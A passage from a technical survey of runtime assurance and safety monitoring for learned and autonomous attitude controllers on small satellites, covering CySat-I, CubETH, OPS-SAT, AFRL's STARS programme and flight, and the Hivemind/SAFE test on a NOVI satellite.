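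The program's first guess is a direct turn to the target, which may break the limits. It replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with a linear approximation around this guess, solves the simpler problem and uses the solution as its next guess. It repeats this until the stopping test passes or it has completed 15 rounds. Because the plan always covers ten points in time, the size of the problem never changes and the software can reserve its memory in advance. The four wheels can produce any torque within a twelve-sided shape, but SOAR simplifies the limits to a smaller six-sided box, which halves the number of torque conditions.

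In 1,000 simulated turns of up to 90 degrees, SOAR always found a plan, usually in about 4 rounds and never in more than 13. If the satellite followed the planned torques without any feedback, it could miss the target by up to 2.2 degrees. Planning with more points in time would reduce this error but take longer.

The solver took up to 65 milliseconds on a 2014 laptop running at 2.2 GHz. SOC-i's processor runs at no more than 500 MHz, so the same work would take at least about 290 milliseconds if speed depended only on the clock, and probably longer. The cap of 15 rounds does not bound the time by itself, because each round calls another iterative solver that needs its own cap. Reynolds and colleagues say that final design decisions must wait for tests on the flight processor.

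Slow computation is less dangerous in SOAR than in a safety filter. If SOAR fails to find a plan, the satellite can stay where it is, but a filter must send a command at every control step.

### From the verified model to the program

A proof about a model applies to the satellite only if the program behaves like the model. Gross's proofs for the switching design assume that calculation takes no time, but a real monitor needs time to calculate after reading its sensors, so it sends a command based on a state that has already changed.

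Engineers often use a tool to translate the model into code. The SOC-i team, for example, designed its attitude software in Simulink and generated C code from it. This avoids errors from translating by hand, but the tool may have faults, and the generated code still depends on hand-written drivers for the sensors and reaction wheels.

Rounding can also stop a clock. A four-byte floating-point number has about seven significant digits. If a clock counts seconds by adding one to such a number, it stops at 16,777,216, after 194 days, because the computer rounds the next sum back to that value. A monitor that then used the clock to time a 60-second wait would never reach the end of it.

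Rounding can also stop a monitor from detecting a violation in other ways. The formula given earlier for pointing error, 2 arccos |δq₄|, is mathematically correct, but in four-byte arithmetic its smallest result above zero is 0.04 degrees, because |δq₄| is so close to one when the error is small. If rounding pushes |δq₄| slightly above one, the arccosine has no real value and the program normally returns a special result called "not a number". Any test of whether this result is greater than a limit is false, so the monitor does nothing. A safer test checks whether the error is within the limit and reports a violation unless the result is true.

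In 1992, a mismatch in numerical precision nearly ended Space Shuttle mission STS-49, whose crew had to reach and repair the Intelsat satellite. The iterative routine that calculated the engine firings for the approach used double precision for the Shuttle's position and velocity but single precision for the limits on the calculation, and it failed to converge. According to Gross, a workaround that relayed the data from the ground saved the mission, and a later analysis found that formal methods would have revealed the error before flight. Operators of a CubeSat may have to wait a day to send such a correction.

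### Sharing the processor

A small satellite's computer has to steer, read sensors, store data and run the radio. SOC-i uses FreeRTOS, a small operating system that switches between tasks by priority. Reynolds and colleagues rejected Linux because it does not guarantee a timely response.

If the controller has a higher priority than the monitor and gets stuck in a loop, the monitor never runs. Giving the monitor the higher priority prevents this, but the monitor can still be late if it shares equipment with other tasks. For example, if a low-priority task is using the wires to the gyroscope when the monitor needs a reading, the monitor must wait for that task to finish. A medium-priority task can interrupt the low-priority one and prolong the wait. Engineers can prevent such interruptions by raising a task's priority while it holds equipment the monitor needs.

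A watchdog timer protects against a computer that has stopped responding. The timer counts down and restarts the computer unless the software resets the timer first. *Architecture-based Design*, by Mavridou, Stachtiari and colleagues, describes a 1U Swiss CubeSat, CubETH, whose main computer has to reset two watchdogs and send a regular "heartbeat" message to the power subsystem. But a program that is still running with wrong numbers will also keep resetting its watchdogs, so they cannot replace a monitor.

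Timing problems are easy to miss in ordinary processor tests. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that such tests often feed recorded data to the software and measure its memory use and speed. The recording stays the same whatever the software commands, so the tests don't show what a late or wrong command would do to the satellite. Processor-in-the-loop testing connects the flight processor to a simulator. Each command changes the simulated satellite's motion, and the simulator sends the resulting measurements back to the processor.

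Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real sensors, wheels and control boards. Hobbs and colleagues suggest injecting sensor and actuator faults at this stage, but they had not yet done so.

### Radiation and restarts

Charged particles from the Sun, deep space and Earth's radiation belts can corrupt data or make a processor malfunction. Radiation-hardened processors resist these effects but are expensive and usually outdated. Dunlap and colleagues note that spacecraft generally use ordinary commercial parts for shorter missions in low Earth orbit, where most CubeSats fly.

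The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it occurs. In the usual four-byte format, flipping the last bit of a network weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸. InnoCube's command limits should keep a corrupted network's output within bounds, but bit flips can also corrupt the stored limits. A single flip can change a limit of 20 degrees per second to 320, so that the monitor never intervenes, or to 5, which causes needless shutdowns. Keeping three copies of each limit and using the value found in at least two of them would take very little memory. A checksum, a number calculated from all the weights, can reveal that one of them has changed.

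Restarting the computer clears many faults but also erases anything the software kept only in RAM. The AFIT design uses a permanent flag to bar a faulty controller. If a restart erased that flag, the controller would regain command and might cause repeated restarts. The flag should therefore be stored in memory that survives a loss of power, and the satellite should start up under its backup controller.

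A restart must not reset the clock, because the attitude estimate depends on the time. SOC-i's clock has its own small battery, so it keeps running when the rest of the satellite has no power.

### Requirements that extend over time

Some requirements concern the order or duration of events, so a single measurement cannot show whether the satellite meets them. In runtime verification, engineers write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and a program checks them against live telemetry. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier applied this method to a 3U CubeSat built by students at Iowa State University in *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*.

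They wrote 22 requirements for the power subsystem. One states that whenever the radio is on, its 3.3-volt supply must be on too. It applies from half an hour after launch until the end of the mission, M:

G[360, M] (radio on → supply on)

G means "at every step in this interval", and the arrow means "implies". The software checks the requirements every five seconds, so step 360 comes after 30 minutes. Three successive readings might look like this:

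| Step | Time since launch | Radio | Supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33 min 20 s | Off | Off | True |
| 401 | 33 min 25 s | On | On | True |
| 402 | 33 min 30 s | On | Off | False |

At step 400 the requirement holds because the radio is off. When the result for a requirement is false, the main computer starts a recovery action chosen in advance for that requirement. For example, if a new error occurs on the wires between the computer and the power subsystem, the computer resets that connection.

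R2U2, the program that evaluates the requirements, is small. Its reported overhead is 0.8%. If that is a share of the computer's 2 MB of program memory, as it appears to be, R2U2 takes up about 16 kB, compared with 180 kB for the mission software.

Aurandt and colleagues tested the system in mock launches on the ground, using the manufacturer's software to switch power supplies and subsystems on or off at the wrong time. The satellite recovered from eight different faults without error. Since the team had written requirements for these faults, the tests show that detection and recovery work, but not how many unforeseen faults the system would catch. The monitoring also exposed a possible error that nobody had planted, in how the power subsystem's firmware recorded low-voltage events, and the subsystem's manufacturer began an investigation.

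The same language could describe attitude control. A requirement might state that whenever the satellite turns faster than 5 degrees per second, its rate must fall below 1 within two minutes:

G (rate > 5 → F[0, 120 s] rate < 1)

F means "at some time in this interval". The requirement allows a short fast turn but not a long tumble, a distinction that a simple threshold cannot express. However, the program may need the full two minutes to confirm a violation. This kind of runtime verification suits slow faults in power or communications, but protecting a camera as it swings towards the Sun requires a monitor that predicts where the camera will point.

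### Which subsystems fail

Aurandt and colleagues put the CubeSat failure rate at about 25%, based on a 2019 survey. Most failures begin in the power, attitude control or communications subsystem. A 2016 study they cite attributes about a third of failures to the power subsystem alone. Together, these figures suggest that power faults end about one CubeSat mission in twelve, although the studies covered different sets of satellites.

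Runtime assurance for attitude control can prevent only some of these losses. It can stop a controller from turning the solar panels away from the Sun, but it cannot repair a broken battery circuit, and the monitor also stops without power. Aurandt and colleagues attribute many failures to poor testing of the assembled satellite before launch, especially at universities. A team with little time may therefore gain more from testing the whole satellite on a bench for a few weeks than from adding a safety filter.

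### Building from checked parts on CubETH

Parts of the flight software that work correctly on their own can still fail when they run together. For example, one task might hold the data connection and wait for the memory while another task holds the memory and waits for the connection. Neither can continue, which is called a deadlock.

The CubETH team tried to rule out such faults by assembling its software from patterns with known properties. In one pattern, a coordinator is either "free" or "taken". A task can start using a shared resource only when the coordinator is free, and only that task can release the resource. Other patterns force actions into a fixed order or allow them only in certain modes. For example, CubETH should send housekeeping data to the radio when it can reach a ground station and otherwise store the data in flash memory.

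Mavridou and colleagues identified nine design patterns and used them to redesign part of CubETH's main control software. Each pattern guarantees a safety property, and combining patterns preserves those properties. The patterns' combined restrictions can still cause a deadlock, so the team used a specialised tool to check the complete model of 49 components and 155 connections, and quickly proved it free of deadlocks.

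A general model checker ran out of memory after four days on the same model. Three of the housekeeping subsystems have 77,274 reachable states each and a fourth has 12,798, which would give about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations if the four were independent. The team then checked the subsystems separately and confirmed the properties in each.

*Robust Software Development for University-Built Satellites* (Ivanov and Bliudze, 2017) reports that the team generated C++ code from an earlier model and compiled it for CubETH's 48 MHz processor. The method should make parts easier to replace, because engineers can write a new driver without changing the satellite's logic. It establishes the order of events but not how long they take. Mavridou and colleagues leave real-time systems for later work, so a monitor built this way would still need its own timing analysis.

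### Small teams and risky updates

University teams usually rewrite flight software for each satellite. Ivanov and Bliudze point out that these teams lack access to the design practices of the large space agencies. SOC-i was its team's first satellite. One or two students worked on each sensor or actuator, and the pandemic closed their workshops.

Short passes make faults harder to diagnose after launch. SOC-i's team expected about one good pass a day, averaging five minutes, and limited the satellite to 170 kB of data a day during experiments. Recording ten four-byte numbers ten times a second would use that allowance in seven minutes. A monitor should therefore save detailed data from the moments around an intervention and send only summaries of the rest.

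Uploading new software can be quick. At 9,600 bits per second, InnoCube's network file would take about a minute and a half, not counting repeated packets. A faulty update is a greater danger because it could leave the satellite unable to receive a correction. InnoCube has two attitude-control computers, one of which normally stays switched off as a spare. For safety reasons, the team rejected a plan to run both at once, which would have required a software update.

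InnoCube's designers made some updates less risky by separating data from code. The software reads the neural network's structure and weights from a file and can store several of these files, so operators can try a new network and go back to the old one without replacing the program. However, a wrong safety limit sent by radio could disable the protection as effectively as a software fault.

### Standards

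ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for runtime assurance in aviation. It appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. It covers complex functions that engineers cannot fully assure by conventional means. When a system uses such a function, the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must meet the level of assurance that the hazard requires.

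Spaceflight does not seem to have a direct equivalent to F3269. The nearest is the non-binding ECSS handbook that InnoCube's Safety Cage draws on, but it addresses machine learning, while F3269 can apply to any complex function. The strict rules for a CubeSat often come from its launch provider. For example, a CubeSat released from the International Space Station may power only its main computer and power subsystem for the first 30 minutes. The CySat-I team made this one of its 22 monitored requirements.

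## Small satellites as testbeds for autonomous control

Engineers try learned controllers on small satellites first because a failure costs relatively little and a new experiment may need only new software. Between 2022 and 2026, four teams flew autonomous control experiments in orbit. The teams gave their software very different amounts of authority, and some onboard safeguards could not overrule it.

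### Why small satellites come first

Mistakes cost more on more valuable spacecraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fact sheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* warns that an AI error on a satellite could cost billions of dollars and lead to the deaths of soldiers who depend on its images and communications. In August 2026, NASA gave up trying to save the $500 million Swift observatory from re-entry, according to Aerospace America's *NASA calls off Swift observatory boost attempt, citing ‘control issue’* (2026). Few owners would let an experimental network steer a spacecraft that valuable.

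An experiment on a CubeSat can be cheap. The European Space Agency (ESA) operated OPS-SAT, a 3U CubeSat, so that outside teams could try new software in orbit. ESA's *HOPAS (Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy)* lists a budget of €50,000 for an attitude-control experiment on OPS-SAT. This covered the experiment but not the satellite, which many teams shared. About 200 experiments had registered to use it by 2023. Small-satellite teams also expect some losses, since roughly a quarter of CubeSats fail.

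A team can correct its mistakes by replacing software in orbit. OPS-SAT had a separate experimental computer that ran Linux and accepted programs in several common languages. Sedaro, a simulation company, reports that it took its autonomy software from concept to a first test in orbit in six months.

Standard parts save time but can limit experiments. OPS-SAT's attitude-control unit was an off-the-shelf product, and an Airbus team that wanted to replace its controller could not get the full specifications. The settings in the unit's documentation produced a weak controller. At first, the unit accepted only wheel speeds from the experimental computer, so the team had to convert every torque command into a change in wheel speed.

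The strongest technical reason to fly is that ground equipment only approximates a satellite's motion. An air bearing floats a test vehicle on a thin cushion of air so that it turns with almost no friction, but gravity still acts on it. If the centre of mass of a 4.2 kg satellite such as InnoCube lies a hundredth of a millimetre to one side of the pivot, gravity produces a torque of

4.2 × 9.81 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ N m.

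This is more than 20 times the torque from InnoCube's residual magnetism. A test on such a bearing would hide the disturbance that builds up momentum in the satellite's wheels in orbit.

### What does not carry over to large spacecraft

Most CubeSats are almost rigid, whereas many large spacecraft carry solar arrays and antennas that bend. If an array swings back and forth once every ten seconds, a controller that reverses its torque every five seconds adds to the swing with each push. Even with a well-timed stop, the array keeps moving after the body has stopped and drags the body with it. The stopping angles calculated earlier for a rigid satellite would be too small for such a spacecraft.

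A monitor that simulates the recovery would need two more state variables for each way the array can bend, and ordinary attitude sensors measure neither directly. *Adaptive attitude maneuver control of a rigid flexible satellite* adds a compensator that estimates and counteracts uncertain disturbances. It uses reinforcement learning only to adjust the parameters of a conventional feedback controller. InnoCube's network had a less cautious role and tended to command the wheels aggressively, which could set a large array swinging.

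Propellant sloshes in its tank, and the spacecraft's inertia changes as the tank empties. A faulty wheel command wastes electricity that the solar panels can replace, but a faulty thruster command permanently uses up propellant and may alter the orbit. The monitor therefore needs limits on total propellant use as well as on the spacecraft's current state.

A control fault also develops faster on a small satellite than on a large one. Wheels that can apply 0.2 N m accelerate a large spacecraft with an inertia of 2,000 kg m² by at most 0.0057 degrees per second squared, so a faulty controller would take about three minutes to spin it up to 1 degree per second. The small satellite in the earlier stopping example can reach that rate in 1.2 seconds. The monitor on a large spacecraft therefore has more time to detect a fault, although the spacecraft also takes longer to stop.

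Large spacecraft also tend to have better sensors, often including several star trackers, so a monitor can use a smaller margin for estimation error. However, their pointing requirements are usually stricter. A pointing error of 1 degree, which counted as success on InnoCube, would be far too large for a space telescope.

An unnecessary interruption matters much more on an operational spacecraft than on a testbed. InnoCube can idle until an operator resets it and lose only part of an experiment, but if a communications satellite turns away from its customers, they lose service immediately. The satellite's owner would probably want a much lower rate of false alarms than a CubeSat experiment could measure in a few hours.

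### What each kind of test can reveal

Teams normally move from cheap tests with many cases to expensive ones with few.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Faulty control logic, over thousands of cases | Whatever the model lacks |
| Flight processor connected to a simulator | Late answers, memory shortages, power use | Real sensors and actuators |
| Air-bearing platform | Behaviour of real actuators and sensors during a turn | Free rotation about every axis, and very small torques |
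| Drones that imitate satellites | Noise, timing and communication among several vehicles | The satellite's own attitude hardware |
| Orbit | Unexpected torques, sensor errors and wheel faults | Large numbers of repeated cases |

A flight experiment can also proceed in steps. The software might first only read the satellite's measurements, then send a short list of preset commands. Next, the team can let it compute commands that the satellite does not execute, which engineers call shadow mode. The software needs to control the satellite only after these steps, preferably within tight limits. Last, the team could deliberately trigger a runtime assurance intervention when a failed intervention would do no harm.

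Each step rules out one possible cause of a failure. If a satellite turns the wrong way when a neural network first takes control, the cause could be the network, the attitude estimate or a reversed connection to a wheel. Sending a preset command first would have exposed the reversed connection.

### The attempt on OPS-SAT

The Airbus experiment, HOPAS, was to put a learning controller on OPS-SAT in five steps. *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan et al., 2023) describes the design and the tests. HOPAS adds a neural network's torque to that of a classical controller. The classical controller keeps the satellite under control from the start, while the network learns to improve on it.

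Unlike InnoCube's network, this one was meant to learn in orbit. The software would try random variations of the network's weights, score how well the satellite pointed with each, and use the best to produce the next set. The idea came from a problem on Solar Orbiter, where friction in the reaction wheels disturbed the pointing in 2020. In a simulation of that fault, HOPAS pointed almost ten times as accurately as a manually retuned controller. Learning needed about a day, but OPS-SAT allowed at most four hours at a time, so the software could save its progress and resume later.

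A controller that changes itself in orbit is a good candidate for runtime assurance, because ground tests cannot cover the network that results from those changes. Airbus had developed safety mechanisms for HOPAS, but on OPS-SAT the team relied on the satellite's ordinary fault protection. The team considered this enough because operators could easily turn the experiment off and the HOPAS mechanisms had never triggered in simulation. The second reason is weak, because faults that were not simulated could still occur in orbit.

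Only the first two steps took place in orbit. In the first, the software only requested attitude measurements. The team had assumed that each request would take much less than half a second. In a three-hour test, 72% took less than half a second, but 17% took more than two seconds and the slowest took 13.35 seconds. Almost 13% of requests failed, and the data connection stopped working for the last hour. A satellite rotating at 3 degrees per second would turn 40 degrees during the longest delay, and neither its controller nor a monitor on the same computer would detect the motion.

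Old measurements could also cause a sudden large change in wheel speed when the connection recovered. A controller that receives the same reading repeatedly commands the same torque repeatedly, and the HOPAS software added up these torques to calculate the wheel speed. In simulation, the sudden change turned the satellite more than 2 degrees off target. The team fixed this by setting the torque to zero whenever no new measurement had arrived.

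In the second step, the software sent preset wheel speeds that should have turned the satellite about its x, y and z axes in succession. The test exposed a sign error in the software, which the team corrected. A sign error is dangerous in a closed loop because it changes the damping torque from −dω to +dω, which speeds up the satellite's rotation. A backup controller that sends its commands through the same faulty software would have the same effect. Limits on wheel speed would still hold, because they apply in both directions.

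Ground testing could not have found this error. The ground copy of OPS-SAT had only one reaction wheel, which the software could not command, and its attitude unit returned a quaternion of four zeros, which describes no orientation. In the orbital test, data were missing during the turn about y, and the satellite's rotation rates drifted when no wheel command was active. ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) calls the result not fully conclusive.

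Corrupted files on the satellite and problems at the ground station took up much of the remaining time. As of the 2023 paper, neither closed-loop control nor the learning algorithm had run in orbit, and Djebko and colleagues report that full closed-loop control with the network was tested only in simulation and on the ground. In simulation, the trained network reduced the average pointing error of a properly tuned controller by only about 0.012 degrees. Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues advise future teams to test the connections to the attitude hardware before anything else.

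### AFRL's STARS programme

AFRL's three-year STARS programme addressed a harder problem, controlling several satellites that inspect or service another spacecraft. The mission was hypothetical, and the programme ran its own tests in simulation and laboratories. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* collects its results, including the 6U filter of McQuinn and colleagues, the laser-pointing tests of Abate and colleagues, and van Wijk's first method for handling disturbances.

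In this design, a neural network trained on the ground proposes an action, and runtime assurance checks it with the combined safety filter and fuel-use switch described earlier. A human operator supervises the result without having to approve each command. The programme developed protection for 14 limits on motion, power, temperature and distance from other objects.

Operators can rank these safety limits, change their values or turn them off. They can also choose among several trained networks, or override the network with scripted commands. The team had hoped to let operators adjust a network's priorities during a mission, for example to save more fuel, but the technique was not mature enough to include in the interface. The safety limits proved much easier to adjust, so operators can also use runtime assurance to direct a controller whose weights nobody can edit by hand. This makes the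 operator part of the safety case, because the interface allows an operator to switch off a limit that the satellite needs.

The interface should show operators when and why the filter intervened, so that they trust the network when it works well and recognise situations it was not trained for. It is not known whether the interface helps operators, and the team left a study with experienced spacecraft operators for later.

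One of the programme's clearest lessons is that a filter active during training can guide a network towards safe behaviour, but the network may come to depend on it. If the filter corrects every dangerous command and the network loses no points, training does not discourage such commands. The network then flies close to the limits and relies on the filter to prevent violations. Deducting points for each intervention counters this. A network trained without that penalty would be especially dangerous if the filter failed in orbit or ran only in shadow mode.

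Other experiments compared different inputs and thrust options for the network. For inspection, which needs only occasional changes of course, networks performed best with a few fixed thrust levels. A continuous range worked better for docking, which needs frequent small corrections. Networks could learn to inspect every point on the target without additional sensors, but the extra sensor data reduced fuel use and shortened training.

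The team also worked with researchers at Stanford to verify a network directly. They proved that a spacecraft using the network to dock in two dimensions would reach the other spacecraft from anywhere in a bounded region and would never hit it above a safe speed. Runtime assurance would be less necessary if such proofs worked for larger problems, but so far they work only for networks with few inputs and outputs and for simple equations of motion.

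For tests with several vehicles, AFRL built a laboratory in which drones imitate satellites. A computer calculates the satellites' orbital motion, including the effect of the Earth's equatorial bulge, and scales it down to the size of the room. The drones follow the calculated paths, and a motion-capture system can feed their measured positions back to the flight software. The network and filter received simulated data in the first tests and measured data in later ones, in which the simulated spacecraft continued its inspection within the safety limits.

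The drones add real noise and tracking errors, but the orbital motion still comes from equations, so the test leaves out any force not included in them. A drone also has to tilt to move sideways, so it cannot freely copy a satellite's orientation. The programme's report states that the complete system "exceeded performance expectations", but gives no figures for the combined tests.

### AFRL's flight of 2026

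On 28 July 2026, AFRL (2026) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat. AFRL's Autonomy Capability Team had trained the network by reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation and in a laboratory. Operators then sent it to the satellite, which was already in orbit. According to AFRL, the network steered the satellite to its mission objective within a single orbit, avoiding hazardous conditions without human intervention. The run therefore lasted at most about an hour and a half, the time one orbit takes.

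The satellite carried two kinds of safeguard, a "watchdog" and "guardrails". The watchdog, which is different from the watchdog timer described earlier, detects when the network approaches a situation the engineers have not verified, and should then hand control to a backup. The guardrails are runtime assurance in the usual sense. Both ran in shadow mode, so they could not change what the satellite did.

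Shadow mode is a sensible step for an untried monitor because a false alarm cannot spoil the experiment. Engineers can check whether the software runs fast enough on the satellite and how often it would have intervened. If it would have made many corrections while the satellite stayed well away from danger, they would know that their margins were too wide.

Shadow mode shows less about how well the guardrails protect the satellite. Suppose the guardrails would have reduced a torque 20 minutes into the run. The full torque reached the wheels instead, so after that the satellite followed a different path from the one it would have taken with the guardrails active. The first calculated intervention is a fair prediction of what active guardrails would do, but any later ones apply to a path that the guardrails might have prevented. Shadow mode also can't test whether a backup takes over smoothly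 or whether the corrected commands keep the satellite safe.

AFRL does not say what would have stopped a faulty network during the flight. The satellite may have relied on an ordinary safe mode, which responds to a fault by turning the solar panels towards the Sun and trying to contact the ground. The STARS report describes such modes as a rudimentary form of runtime assurance.

AFRL's announcement does not name the satellite or the target, and it omits the flight date, the number of turns, the measured pointing error, the kinds of hazard and the number of times either safeguard would have intervened. The guardrails may be based on the filters from STARS, in which the Autonomy Capability Team took part, but AFRL does not confirm this. The flight is good evidence that a second organisation has used a learned controller to control a CubeSat's attitude, but without data, outsiders cannot judge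 how well the controller performed.

### Which flight came first

Some press accounts presented AFRL's flight as a breakthrough. Kuper, in *US Air Force demonstrates AI control of satellite in orbit*, calls it a major technological milestone and mentions neither InnoCube nor shadow mode. Darth Sahara (2026) titled an article *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите* ("The US military has for the first time handed control of a satellite to artificial intelligence in orbit"). That may be true of the US military, but AFRL's own announcement does not claim a world first.

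InnoCube's network controlled its satellite on 30 October 2025, nine months before AFRL's announcement, and the University of Würzburg publicised the flight that autumn. NASA's Deep Space One, launched in 1998, had already carried an experiment called Remote Agent, in which software made its own decisions and ran the spacecraft without human supervision for a combined 24 hours. The published evidence supports a narrower claim for InnoCube, that it was the first satellite on which a learned controller successfully turned the spacecraft by commanding its actuators.

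### One real satellite and five virtual ones

In August 2026 two companies reported a test of software that decides what a satellite should do next. Shield AI (2026), a defence company, ran its Hivemind autonomy software, originally developed for aircraft, on a NOVI Space satellite. It ran alongside Sedaro's Autonomy Framework for the Edge (SAFE), which checks decisions before the satellite carries them out. The results below are the companies' own claims, and they have not released the underlying data.

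The experiment used a constellation of one real satellite, NOVI, and five virtual ones. Defence Connect's *Shield AI demonstrates Hivemind autonomy in orbit aboard NOVI satellite* describes this setup, but the SatNews account omits the virtual satellites. Hivemind balanced imaging tasks, battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health across all six. NOVI acted as the leader and carried out 189 commands in 24 hours, all generated by Hivemind and approved by SAFE. The test therefore shows that the software can run in orbit and direct one satellite, but it provides no evidence about radio links between real satellites or about what happens when one of them fails to respond.

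SAFE resembles the implicit monitors described earlier because it simulates the consequences of a decision in advance. In an earlier test on a NOVI satellite, Sedaro ran 150 simulations of the spacecraft's orbit, power supply, control system and flight software, and reports that they ran more than 200 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating a 90-minute orbit takes 27 seconds. This is far too slow to check a wheel command every second, but 189 commands a day average only one every 7.6 minutes.

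The computer, with two 1.3 GHz processor cores and 8 GB of memory, was also much more powerful than InnoCube's. The method would need a far simpler model to run on a typical CubeSat.

Shield AI reports how many commands SAFE approved but not how many it rejected. The reasons for any rejections would help designers of similar systems, and if there were none, the test shows little about whether the check would catch a bad decision. Testing SAFE with one deliberately unsafe request would have been more informative than testing it with another hundred harmless ones.

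In a second experiment, Sedaro's software, without Hivemind, raised the rate at which the satellite initiated contact through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points. The companies give neither the original rate nor the number of attempts, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. A rise from 90% to 98% would eliminate four fifths of the failures, but a rise from 40% to 48% would leave most of them.

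Software that chooses a satellite's tasks needs less authority than software that controls its torque. Hivemind helped decide where the satellite should point, but the published accounts do not describe it commanding the reaction wheels. The satellite's usual attitude controller probably carried out the turns. In a similar design by Whitney and Melville (2025) for a 3U CubeSat, a learned agent selects high-level actions, such as turning towards the Sun, and conventional algorithms carry them out. If those algorithms enforce their own limits, a poor choice may waste an observation or drain the battery, but it should not make the satellite spin faster and faster.

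### How the trials compare

| | OPS-SAT | InnoCube | AFRL's CubeSat | NOVI satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Classical controller with a network that learns in orbit; neither closed the loop there | Network trained on the ground | Network trained on the ground | Hivemind, which chooses tasks |
| Authority in orbit | Preset wheel speeds | Direct control of wheel torque | Control of orientation; actuators not stated | Commands for imaging, pointing and other tasks |
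| Assurance | Satellite's ordinary fault protection | Active limits and automatic shutdown | Watchdog and guardrails in shadow mode | Simulation and approval before each command |
| Duration | Three hours of measurements and short wheel tests | Up to 15 minutes per experiment | Within one orbit | 24 hours |
| Published data | Timing statistics and plots | Telemetry and detailed results | None | Totals only |

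The durations are not directly comparable, because the controllers made decisions at very different rates. In a 15-minute experiment, InnoCube's network could issue about 900 sets of wheel commands, nearly five times as many as the NOVI satellite carried out in a day. A wrong wheel command also takes effect within seconds, while a badly chosen task may take minutes or hours to cause harm.

InnoCube is the only one of the four whose performance outsiders can check in detail. Djebko and colleagues published telemetry recorded every two seconds, including the satellite's attitude, rotation rates and wheel speeds. Another team could use it to recalculate the settling times, or to test whether its own monitor would have raised a false alarm when the Z wheel's reading jumped. A similar record of the guardrails' calculated responses during AFRL's flight would be especially useful, because no other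 team has reported running this kind of monitor alongside a learned attitude controller in orbit.
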